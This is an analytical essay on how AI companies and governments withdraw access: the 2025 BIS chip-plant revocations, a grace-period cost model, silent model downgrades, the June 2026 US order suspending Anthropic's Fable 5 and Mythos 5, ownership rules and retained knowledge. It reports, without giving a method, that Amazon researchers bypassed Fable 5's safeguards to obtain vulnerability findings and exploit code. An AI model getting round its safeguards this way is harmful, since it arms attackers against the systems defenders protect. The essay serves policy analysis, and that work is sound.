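In 2025 the US government withdrew trusted status from three foreign-owned chip plants in China and gave them four months' notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended the authorizations of a Samsung plant, an SK Hynix plant, and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The bureau announced the decision on August 29 and published the rule on September 2. The rule took effect 120 days after publication, on December 31.

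According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, Samsung and SK Hynix had been able to bring almost anything covered by US export rules into their Chinese plants without individual licences since 2023. The main exception was certain equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The former Intel plant had a narrower approval. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said its plant in Nanjing would lose its status on the same day, although the government had never made that status public.

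The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" because a few foreign companies could supply their Chinese plants without licences, while no US-owned plant could. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said such loopholes put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. The bureau didn't accuse any of the plants of misusing American technology. The published rule states only that the committee in charge of the programme had decided to remove them.

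The bureau could have acted faster, because its regulations set no notice period for revoking validated status and the 2018 export-control statute exempts such rules from the usual public comment and delay. But the government had no misuse to stop, and revoking the status abruptly could have left working factories without spare parts.

From December 31, suppliers would need licences again. The bureau expected about 1,000 extra applications a year and estimated that filling them in would take 495 hours in total, or just under half an hour each. The estimate excludes the wait for a decision. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, doubted that the bureau could clear the applications in time to avoid disrupting production, given its existing delays. The bureau said it intended to approve licences to keep the plants running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.

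Tom's Hardware's *US grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reported that the government approved annual licences for the two companies one day before their old status ended. The licences replaced that status and allowed the companies to ship chipmaking equipment to their Chinese plants throughout 2026. For almost the whole grace period, the companies had therefore known what the bureau intended but had no licence they could rely on.

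A one-year licence also creates a new deadline every December. In November 2026, TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* reported that SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for equipment to maintain its Dalian plant. Another application had stalled over the meaning of "expand". SK Hynix wanted to install equipment in an empty cleanroom and argued that this would add no capacity, because it had built the room in 2023. Kessler held to the ban on expansion, but his department had not formally refused the licence. Executives from SK Hynix's American subsidiary had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August.

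A long notice period is less useful if users can adjust only by getting a new permit from the authority that is withdrawing the old one. If an AI company tells a firm to reapply for a lower tier, the company should start the notice period when it is ready to process the application, and pause the period while the firm waits for an answer. The company should also define the terms most likely to cause a dispute. For example, a firm that may finish "existing projects" needs to know whether that includes a second test for the same client.

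### Goods already on their way

When export officials change a rule, they usually include a saving clause that lets goods already at sea finish the journey under the old one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports restricted to eight more entities* describes such a clause for parties in Russia, China and Burma newly added to the Entity List. Goods already aboard a carrier on December 11 to fill an actual order could go ahead if the export was completed before January 10, but exporters couldn't use the extra month to send new shipments.

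The bureau can combine a saving clause with a longer delay, as it did in a January 2025 rule on advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Exporters didn't have to follow most of the rule until May 15. Two days before that date, the government announced that it would rescind the rule. Exporters who had put off preparing were better off than those who had started early, which gives exporters little reason to prepare early next time.

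Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008), once officials tell an exporter that a transaction needs a licence because of the recipient or intended use of the goods, the exporter must stop the shipment until it has one, even if the goods are already in transit. The bureau can also order the goods returned, or unloaded at any port on the way. By contrast, suppliers had four months to complete their deliveries under the rule that removed the chip plants, although that rule has no saving clause.

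An AI agent may be halfway through a long task when a developer's policy changes. The developer could let tasks that were already running when it sent the notice continue for another 48 hours, and use its logs to confirm when each began.

### Deadlines for stronger security

AI companies also set deadlines for users they don't suspect of anything. OpenAI gave individuals already approved for Daybreak until October 1, 2026 to turn on Advanced Account Security and register a hardware key. Anthropic's stricter sign-in rules and its ban on API keys in Defense Access take effect on December 15, 70 days after it introduced its three tiers.

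Some of OpenAI's users could have trouble meeting its requirement to turn on Advanced Account Security. The setting isn't available on enterprise-managed accounts and may not be available on other workspace accounts, but individual Blue users in a Business workspace still have to meet the requirement. Users can get a reminder to turn on a setting their account doesn't offer, in which case OpenAI advises them to contact support. Two models of TrustKey security key also don't qualify, so users who bought one have to buy a different key.

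A developer can catch many of these problems by checking two weeks before the deadline who hasn't complied and asking them why. It should extend the deadline for anyone who can show that the developer's system is preventing them from complying. Business customers may need more time anyway, because a firm with API keys in thirty automated systems has to change and test each one, while an individual can register a key in minutes.

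### Calculating a grace period

A simple model can show how long a grace period should be. Let *p* be the probability that the user is misusing access, *h* the harm that a misuser does each day, and *g* the length of the grace period in days. *T* is the cost of an abrupt stop. This cost falls as the user prepares, at a rate set by the adjustment time *τ* (the Greek letter tau). After *τ* days about 37% of the cost remains, and after twice as long about 14%. The company should choose the *g* that minimises

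*p* × *h* × *g* + *T* × e^(−*g*/*τ*)

The first part is the expected harm from misuse during the grace period, which grows every day. The second is the disruption that remains when access ends, which shrinks every day, but by less each time. The total is lowest when one more day would add as much expected harm as it removes in disruption:

*p* × *h* = (*T*/*τ*) × e^(−*g*/*τ*)

Solving for *g* gives

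*g* = *τ* × ln(*T* / (*p* × *h* × *τ*))

If *T* is no larger than *p* × *h* × *τ*, the best grace period is zero. The table uses *h* = 10, *T* = 30 and *τ* = 10.

| Chance of misuse | Best grace period | Expected harm during it | Remaining disruption | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 days | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 18 days | 9.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 11 days | 11.0 | 10.0 | 21.0 |
| 20% | 4 days | 8.1 | 20.0 | 28.1 |
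| 30% | None | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 60% | None | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

At a 1% chance of misuse, an abrupt stop would cause a loss of 30 units, almost seven times as much as a 34-day grace period. A 120-day period would cause a loss of 12 units, also more than the 34-day period, because the user has almost finished adjusting after five weeks but the risk of misuse keeps adding up.

The formula gives a bad answer if the company can still find out whether the user is guilty. For a user with an 8.3% chance of guilt after a single alert, it produces a grace period of 13 days. But if a reviewer could settle the question by calling the client, the company shouldn't let a suspected attacker carry on for two weeks. It should suspend access, make the call, and use the formula only if the user turns out to be innocent but has to leave the tier anyway.

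Slower adjustment can make the best grace period longer or shorter. At a 1% chance of misuse, raising *τ* from 10 days to 30 lengthens the best period from 34 days to 69. At a 5% chance, raising *τ* from 10 days to 60 cuts the best period from 18 days to none, because each day of preparation achieves too little to justify the risk. An honest firm in that position needs another form of help rather than more time, for example access limited to its current contracts.

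The model also counts the harm from disruption in full even if the user is guilty, although few people would mind disrupting an attacker. Multiplying *T* by 1 − *p* corrects this, but makes little difference when suspicion is low. At a 10% chance of misuse, it shortens the grace period from 11 days to 10.

### When a warning helps the wrongdoer

A guilty user who learns that access will end in 11 days may rush to launch every attack they had planned, copy as much as they can, or create new credentials.

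Suppose the warning prompts a guilty user to do an extra burst of damage, *S*. This adds *p* × *S* to the expected harm from giving any notice, where *p* is the chance that the user is guilty. At a 10% chance of misuse, the grace period reduces expected harm by 9 units compared with an abrupt stop, so it is worthwhile only if *S* is below 90, or nine days of ordinary misuse. At 1%, the limit rises to about 2,560, or more than eight months of ordinary misuse. A company can therefore safely warn most users who are losing access because of a policy change, but it should be much more careful with anyone it has a specific reason to distrust.

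The provider can also limit a burst of requests during the grace period by holding the user to their normal volume and stopping them from adding people, keys or cloud accounts. It could end access for the most dangerous tasks on the first day and let routine ones continue.

If the company suspects an attack, it should send the notice when access stops. Sometimes it cannot choose the timing, as with the same-day cut-off on June 12, 2026, which followed a US government order.

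### What to put in the notice

A notice should let an honest user work out what to do without having to ask. For example:

"Your Red Team Access ends at noon UTC on March 31 because your firm no longer runs attack simulations. You will keep Defense Access. You may finish tests that began before today, but you can't add users or link new cloud accounts. Please keep your logs until June 30. If we have the facts wrong, reply by March 17, and your current access will continue until we answer."

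The last sentence is suitable only if nobody suspects misuse. A suspension notice should instead give the date of the next decision and identify the evidence that could affect that decision, such as a client's written permission. It should also make clear whether the firm can still use the public model for ordinary tasks, because a firm that thinks it has lost all access may abandon work it could have finished.

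OpenAI's revocation notices for individual Daybreak users state which security or plan requirement the account no longer meets, so the user knows what to fix. A user who fails identity verification gets less help, because OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind the result. Keeping some details of an identity check secret makes it harder to get past with a forgery, but an honest user who isn't told that their photograph was blurred may keep making the same mistake.

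The developer normally sends notice to a firm's administrator, but if the administrator is the suspect, it should send the notice to somebody else with authority at the firm.

### Hidden downgrades

A company can also reduce what a user gets without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. In the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, Anthropic disclosed that it would silently send some requests related to advanced AI development to a less capable model. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

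Anthropic kept the restriction itself, saying that its terms forbid using its models to build competing AI systems and that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Some critics objected to the restriction as well. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it.

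The dispute concerned a public model, but the same question arises when a company lowers a vetted user's access. Secrecy has an advantage because an attacker who sees exactly which requests trigger a fallback can reword them until one gets through. Without that information, the attacker may blame the model for a mediocre answer and give up.

Honest users may also misread a mediocre answer, which can cause harm. Suppose a tester asks the model to attack a hospital's new login system, and the request silently goes to a weaker model, which finds nothing. The tester may report that the system is secure. If the model had visibly refused, the tester would have known to use another method. Users who don't know they have been downgraded also can't get a mistaken downgrade corrected.

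A company can tell the user that a fallback has happened without revealing which words triggered it, and still get much of the security benefit. Evidence strong enough to justify deceiving a particular user will usually also justify a short suspension, which stops the suspected attack more reliably and doesn't give an innocent tester false results.

Hidden downgrades can also happen by accident. If a user approved for Daybreak Red sends a request to GPT-6.1 Terra through OpenAI's API without specifying the Daybreak setting, the standard safeguards apply. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. If each response included its access tier, the user could spot a downgrade immediately, whether it came from a wrong setting or a decision by the company.

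## Withdrawing access from a whole class of users

A class withdrawal ends access for everyone who shares some feature, such as a nationality or an owner, without judging any of them individually. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everybody.

### From release to restoration

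On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted senior officials that Thursday. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

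At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" until further notice. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

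Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all users and left its older models running.

On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, perhaps because officials trusted a list of known users more than the filters on a public model. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with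 the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

### The government's reasons and the replies

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick mentioned this risk in the letter. But he gave no facts to support it, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Most other accounts of the government's reasons come from people who spoke afterwards, many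 anonymously.

| Claim | Who made it | Reply or conflicting account |
|---|---|---|
| The models could reach foreign military intelligence | Lutnick, in the June 12 letter | Lutnick gave no supporting facts |
| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5 | David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, in a public post | Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the order a misunderstanding |
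| The National Security Agency (NSA) looked at Amazon's findings | An unnamed White House official | Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | An unnamed person | Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model | An unnamed person familiar with Anthropic | Unnamed officials said they had spent hours asking it to cooperate |
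| Safeguards were now good enough for trusted partners | Lutnick, in the June 26 letter | Lutnick didn't describe the safeguards |

Anthropic and the government agree that a bypass existed but disagree about how much it mattered. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, officials say they felt they had "proof".

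Anthropic replied that, in its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic had a large financial interest in the answer, and its account changed. Its first version, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentioned minor vulnerabilities that were already known, but no exploit code.

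Many outside experts took Anthropic's side. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an open letter from more than 100 of them, including people at Adobe and Nvidia. The letter said that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take strong tools from defenders when Chinese models were only months behind. Anthropic disputes part of this, saying Mythos 5 does such work better than any other model. The experts' objection still applies to Fable 5 if the bypass didn't release those stronger abilities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI".

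The suspicion about China is harder to assess. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, relied on one unnamed source and could not establish which group had gained access or how. Later reports pointed to a customer Anthropic had approved. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites Wired's finding that, days before the order, the White House had asked Anthropic to revoke Mythos access for SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, and that Anthropic complied immediately. SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. The concern was mainly about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive Chinese interests. SK Telecom denies having any ties to China.

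Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a Washington Post account of how Anthropic's relationship with officials soured. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, Anthropic took several days to name the additional organisations, which led officials to begin reviewing export controls. Gizmodo cautions that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

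If SK Telecom was the China-linked group, an ordinary revocation had already ended its access before June 12. The episode could explain why officials had stopped trusting Anthropic to choose its users, but it doesn't explain why every other foreign national should lose access too.

### The case for acting within hours

A safeguard bypass can be as simple as a piece of text, so it can spread in minutes, and Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If a hostile group already had the method, every day of negotiation gave it another day to use it. A successful attack on a power grid may do permanent damage, whereas Anthropic could switch the model back on within a day of getting permission. Officials also had reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that the bypass was harmless, because Anthropic was selling the model. According to Sacks, they first asked Anthropic to fix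 the flaw or take the model down.

Export law let the government act very quickly. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public comment that a new rule normally needs. Commerce alone could bar every foreign national from both models this way, although putting a single foreign factory on the Entity List takes a vote of several departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that such letters don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that the letter restricting these models had no interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied that the decision rested on a phone call, and said it followed an evaluation of the risks.

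These arguments support a suspension of a few days. They give weaker support for an 18-day ban and none for choosing users by nationality. A bypass works for anyone who types it, so an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign spy. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* concludes that the focus on foreign nationals was most likely a result of the only legal tool immediately available. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had permission for security work and had no need to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

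Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that applies to users of any nationality. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The filter didn't exist on June 12, but Anthropic might have sent all of Fable 5's coding requests to the older model while it built one. Programmers would have had a worse tool for two weeks, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

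### Faults in the order's design

Anthropic couldn't tell from the letter what it had to fix. Officials may have wanted to keep details of the bypass out of a letter that could leak, as it did within days, but they could still have described the behaviour that worried them and the test a fix had to pass. On June 18 four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence the department had required, what criteria it would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether officials had held other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Even after the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns, particularly about foreign access. Another AI company couldn't have learned from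 the two letters how to avoid a similar order.

Anthropic also had no way to identify the class of users Lutnick chose. Even checking passports wouldn't have been enough, because export law doesn't count a foreign citizen with permanent US residence as a foreign person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the problem goes beyond people who log in directly. A foreign employee of an American bank may reach the model through an internal tool, an API connection or an automated agent, and Anthropic may see only the bank's requests. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep the model from some of the researchers needed to fix it. Lutnick exempted the foreign staff two weeks later.

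CEPA, a think tank, observes that users had "no warning or transition period", whereas the chip plants in China had 120 days. An emergency can justify immediate action, but the order made no exception for defenders in the middle of their work. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later.

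The list of approved organisations eased the shutdown but gave its members little assurance of continued access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed firm couldn't safely plan a six-month project around Mythos 5. The list also mattered beyond Anthropic, because on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

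Finally, Lutnick may not have had the legal authority. The military-intelligence rule he cited applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but he used it against people from every country. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's opinions, still on its website, treat remote access to cloud software as outside export control. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Anthropic could have suspended its own product without this legal uncertainty, which is one reason to decide in advance what evidence would lead a developer to suspend a product voluntarily.

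### Withdrawal by ownership

Ownership is usually easier to check than nationality, because companies keep records of their shareholders and a developer can ask for those records before it approves a customer.

The Entity List's 50% ownership rule took effect on September 29, 2025, the day the bureau issued it, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* describes the rule as closing a loophole that let foreign companies get around export restrictions. If a subsidiary's listed owners face different limits, the strictest apply to it, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* (2025). The bureau also issued a temporary licence that let a few transactions continue until November 28.

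China agreed to suspend its export controls on rare earths in exchange for the rule's one-year suspension, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension freed affiliates in every country, and it didn't depend on any finding that they had become safer. An AI company shouldn't treat such a lifted restriction as evidence that a customer is trustworthy. The rule was due to return in November 2026 unless the government took further action, according to Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule for one year* (2025), so anyone relying on it should check the current regulations.

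Anthropic introduced its own restriction based on ownership in September 2025. It had long refused to sell in China and some other places, but companies from those places were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new terms exclude companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 50% ownership, direct or indirect. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the change by citing home-country laws that can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The danger comes from the owner's legal position, so Anthropic doesn't need to show that the subsidiary has misused anything.

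The two rules cover different companies. If a listed Chinese firm owns exactly half of a joint venture, the venture falls under the US rule but not under Anthropic's threshold. If an unlisted Chinese firm owns all of a subsidiary in Singapore, only Anthropic's rule applies. Neither rule addresses the complaint about SK Telecom, which concerned a Korean group's investments in China rather than Chinese ownership of the carrier. A developer that worries about such links has to examine each customer individually.

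An ownership rule is also easier to comply with than a nationality rule. A testing firm can buy out a Chinese shareholder and apply again, but its Canadian engineer can't change nationality to finish a project.

### The NSA's lost access

The June shutdown also cut off users the order did not target. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reported that some analysts at the NSA, an American intelligence agency, learned a week after the order that they would lose the model. Nobody had accused them of anything. A journalist, citing an unnamed official, wrote that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to test them, had authority to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. When Anthropic withdrew the model from its partners, the red teams had no separate authorization to use it. One source thought the agency might still be able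 to use earlier versions under other arrangements.

In February the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, moved to cut off the agency's supplier, Anthropic, as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview anyway. The dispute didn't cause the agency's loss of access in June, but it had already given the agency reason to plan for one.

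A defender that can't afford a gap needs an agreement in its own name and a tested alternative from another company.

### When a class rule makes sense

In the earlier example of 10 misusers among 10,000 users, a shared feature would justify suspension by itself only if misuse were about 20 times more common among users who share it than among users overall. Suspension was worthwhile there only above a 2% chance of guilt, and 0.1% of users are misusers. Suspending all 10,000 would do 9,990 units of harm to innocent people and prevent 500. Without such a feature, suspending everyone would be justified only if each misuser could do about 1,000 units of harm, which is roughly what officials were implying about Fable 5.

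Few features predict misuse well enough to justify withdrawing access from everyone who shares them. Control by a hostile government might, because the government can order a company it controls to misuse the capability, and the company may be unable to refuse. Nationality alone almost certainly doesn't, particularly when the class includes citizens of close allies. If a safeguard is faulty, the developer should switch off the affected function for everyone who can reach it.

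Somebody first has to judge how serious the fault is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first measure, and officials could have run their own tests to challenge that score. Since the companies drafting the scale also sell models, a public testing body should be able to do the scoring. Overreacting can also do harm. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, whom Nolan quotes, warned that the June order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

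The developer should also work out exceptions to a class withdrawal beforehand. The engineers who will repair the fault should keep access from the first hour, whatever their nationality. So should individually vetted users who already have permission for whatever the bypass unlocks. A hospital security team fighting off an intruder could keep access for that incident only, with a person monitoring its use. Anyone the developer put in the class by mistake, such as a permanent resident it took for a foreign person, should be able to send one document and get an answer within a day.

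Lutnick's second letter included a workable exception of this kind. It let listed organisations give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees, so access depended on the employer's checks rather than the employee's nationality. But the list included only American institutions, and a British bank with equally good controls had no published way to join it. An exception should depend on evidence that any user could supply, such as identity checks on staff and written authority to test the systems involved.

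## Knowledge and material the user keeps

Revoking access stops a user from getting new help from a model, but the user keeps whatever they have already learned or saved. A penetration-testing firm that loses Red Team Access on Friday still has the exploit the model helped it write on Thursday, and its testers still remember how it works. The June order against Anthropic had the same limit. Foreign users had access to Fable 5 for three days before the shutdown, and they kept whatever it had written for them.

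A former user may keep four different things, and each loses its value in a different way.

| What the user keeps | Example from an older system | Example from an AI programme | What reduces its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical material | A vial of anthrax bacteria | A virus grown with a model's advice | Transfer or destruction |
| Files | A secret report | Working exploit code | Software patches |
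| Explicit knowledge | The dimensions of a controlled machine part | How a particular flaw works | Patches, or publication |
| Practised skill | A weapons designer's judgement | A tester's sense of where a program will break | Lack of practice |

Explicit knowledge is anything a person can write down or explain. Tacit knowledge is practised skill that people can't fully put into words, so they usually learn it by working beside someone who has it.

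### Destroying pathogens

Physical material is the easiest to deal with, because a laboratory can hand over a vial or destroy it. A laboratory that is suspended or loses its registration must follow the government's instructions for its select agents. It can't avoid this duty by asking to end its registration, because under the federal rules in the eCFR, the government grants that request only if the laboratory no longer has or uses any select agents. When the scientist in charge of a project leaves, the laboratory must audit everything in long-term storage under that person's control.

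Under the select agent rules, a laboratory can show that material no longer counts as a select agent by treating it with a validated procedure and confirming the result with a viability test, which checks whether anything in it can still grow. There is no such test for computer files, because an inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one laptop but not that nobody copied it first.

Even for pathogens, the check covers only material that the laboratory has declared or inspectors have found. A scientist could hide a tiny sample and grow a new culture from it. The rules cover organisms, toxins and some genetic material but not knowledge, so a microbiologist who loses access to a bacterium can still describe how to grow it.

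### Secrecy for life

The clearance system tries to control what people do with the secrets they learn. Before they see any classified information, clearance holders sign a non-disclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. They must also return classified material when their access ends. At an exit briefing, a security officer reminds them of these duties and asks them to sign an acknowledgement. CIA employees and people with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit relevant writings for prepublication review, in which officials check them for secrets.

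In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a former CIA employee's duty to get the agency's approval before publishing anything about it. Frank Snepp agreed to this when he joined in 1968 and signed a similar agreement when he left in 1976. He then published a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

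Snepp still lost, and the court imposed a constructive trust on his profits, which meant he held them for the government and had to hand them over. By the time of the lawsuit he had received about $60,000 in advances. He also had to submit his future writings for review. The majority reasoned that nobody could quantify the damage, and that a trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal the secrets it wanted to protect. Three justices dissented, arguing that the agreement existed to protect secrets, that Snepp had revealed none, and that neither a statute nor his contracts authorised the remedy.

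An AI company that copied this arrangement could prove a breach without proving harm, by showing that a user had agreed to ask before publishing an exploit and didn't. But the company couldn't count on getting the same remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the exceptional trust that the CIA places in its officers, and refused to treat Snepp's agreement like a private employee's promise not to compete. A customer doesn't normally owe a supplier that kind of loyalty. A broad review clause would also let a company block research that embarrassed it. A narrower clause could cover only working exploits for unpatched flaws and expire when the patch came out.

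Taking someone's profits also doesn't stop a person who publishes for free or uses an exploit in secret. In 2019 a federal court ruled that the US government was entitled to the proceeds of Edward Snowden's memoir. By then Snowden was living in Russia, and the secrets he had leaked had been public for six years.

### Exports that nobody can recall

If an engineer in Texas explains a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting foreign colleague, US law treats this as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, even if the colleague never leaves Texas. This is called a deemed export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the release can happen through a conversation, a written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the technology.

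The export is complete as soon as the colleague has the information. Officials can punish an unlawful release and forbid further releases, but they can't make the colleague forget. If the colleague later explains the process to someone from a third country, that is a new release and may need its own licence.

American export rules used to cover more uses of a person's own knowledge. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad as a release of technology. The current definition, which dates from 2016, leaves this out. Passing on controlled technology still counts as a release, but using one's own experience no longer does by itself.

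Goods are easier to track than knowledge. BIS bars anyone from buying, storing, using, selling or servicing an item they know has been, or is about to be, exported illegally. This ban continues to apply to a smuggled machine, but the chip plants that lost trusted status in 2025 kept the machines they had received lawfully.

A developer could make the same distinction in its contract. A firm that loses Red Team Access because it has stopped simulating attacks could keep using its old reports and tools. A firm that lied in its application would have to stop using everything it got through the lie. This duty would bind only the firm, though, not a stranger who bought the files.

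### Why instructions aren't enough

Files are more dangerous if anyone can follow them. Research on weapons programmes suggests that often they can't.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers had to judge how far to trust their computer programs, which only approximated a nuclear explosion, and they learned to do this over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing designs tested. Information wasn't enough for other countries either. The Soviet Union had a description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had helped build it, yet both took longer to build a bomb than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for a generation, people might have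 to partly reinvent the bomb.

War damage and a shortage of uranium also slowed the Soviet programme, so a lack of tacit knowledge explains only some of the delay. An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years, though they didn't have to build it.

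People often discover what knowledge they're missing when they try to build something. In the 2000s the United States struggled to make more of a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, because few records of the process survived and most of the people who knew it had left. Engineers eventually found that the process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers hadn't recognised, so nobody could have written that step down.

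Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found similar problems in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). A Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received production instructions and experienced staff from an older plant but still needed years to make the process work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to produce an effective biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame on secrecy and poor management, which kept people from sharing what they knew and learning from mistakes.

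These histories cover a handful of secret programmes, and each failure had several causes. They still give a developer reason to treat a practised team as a greater risk than written instructions. Revoking access may remove more capability if it leads the team to break up than if it only makes them delete their files.

### Skill after the model is gone

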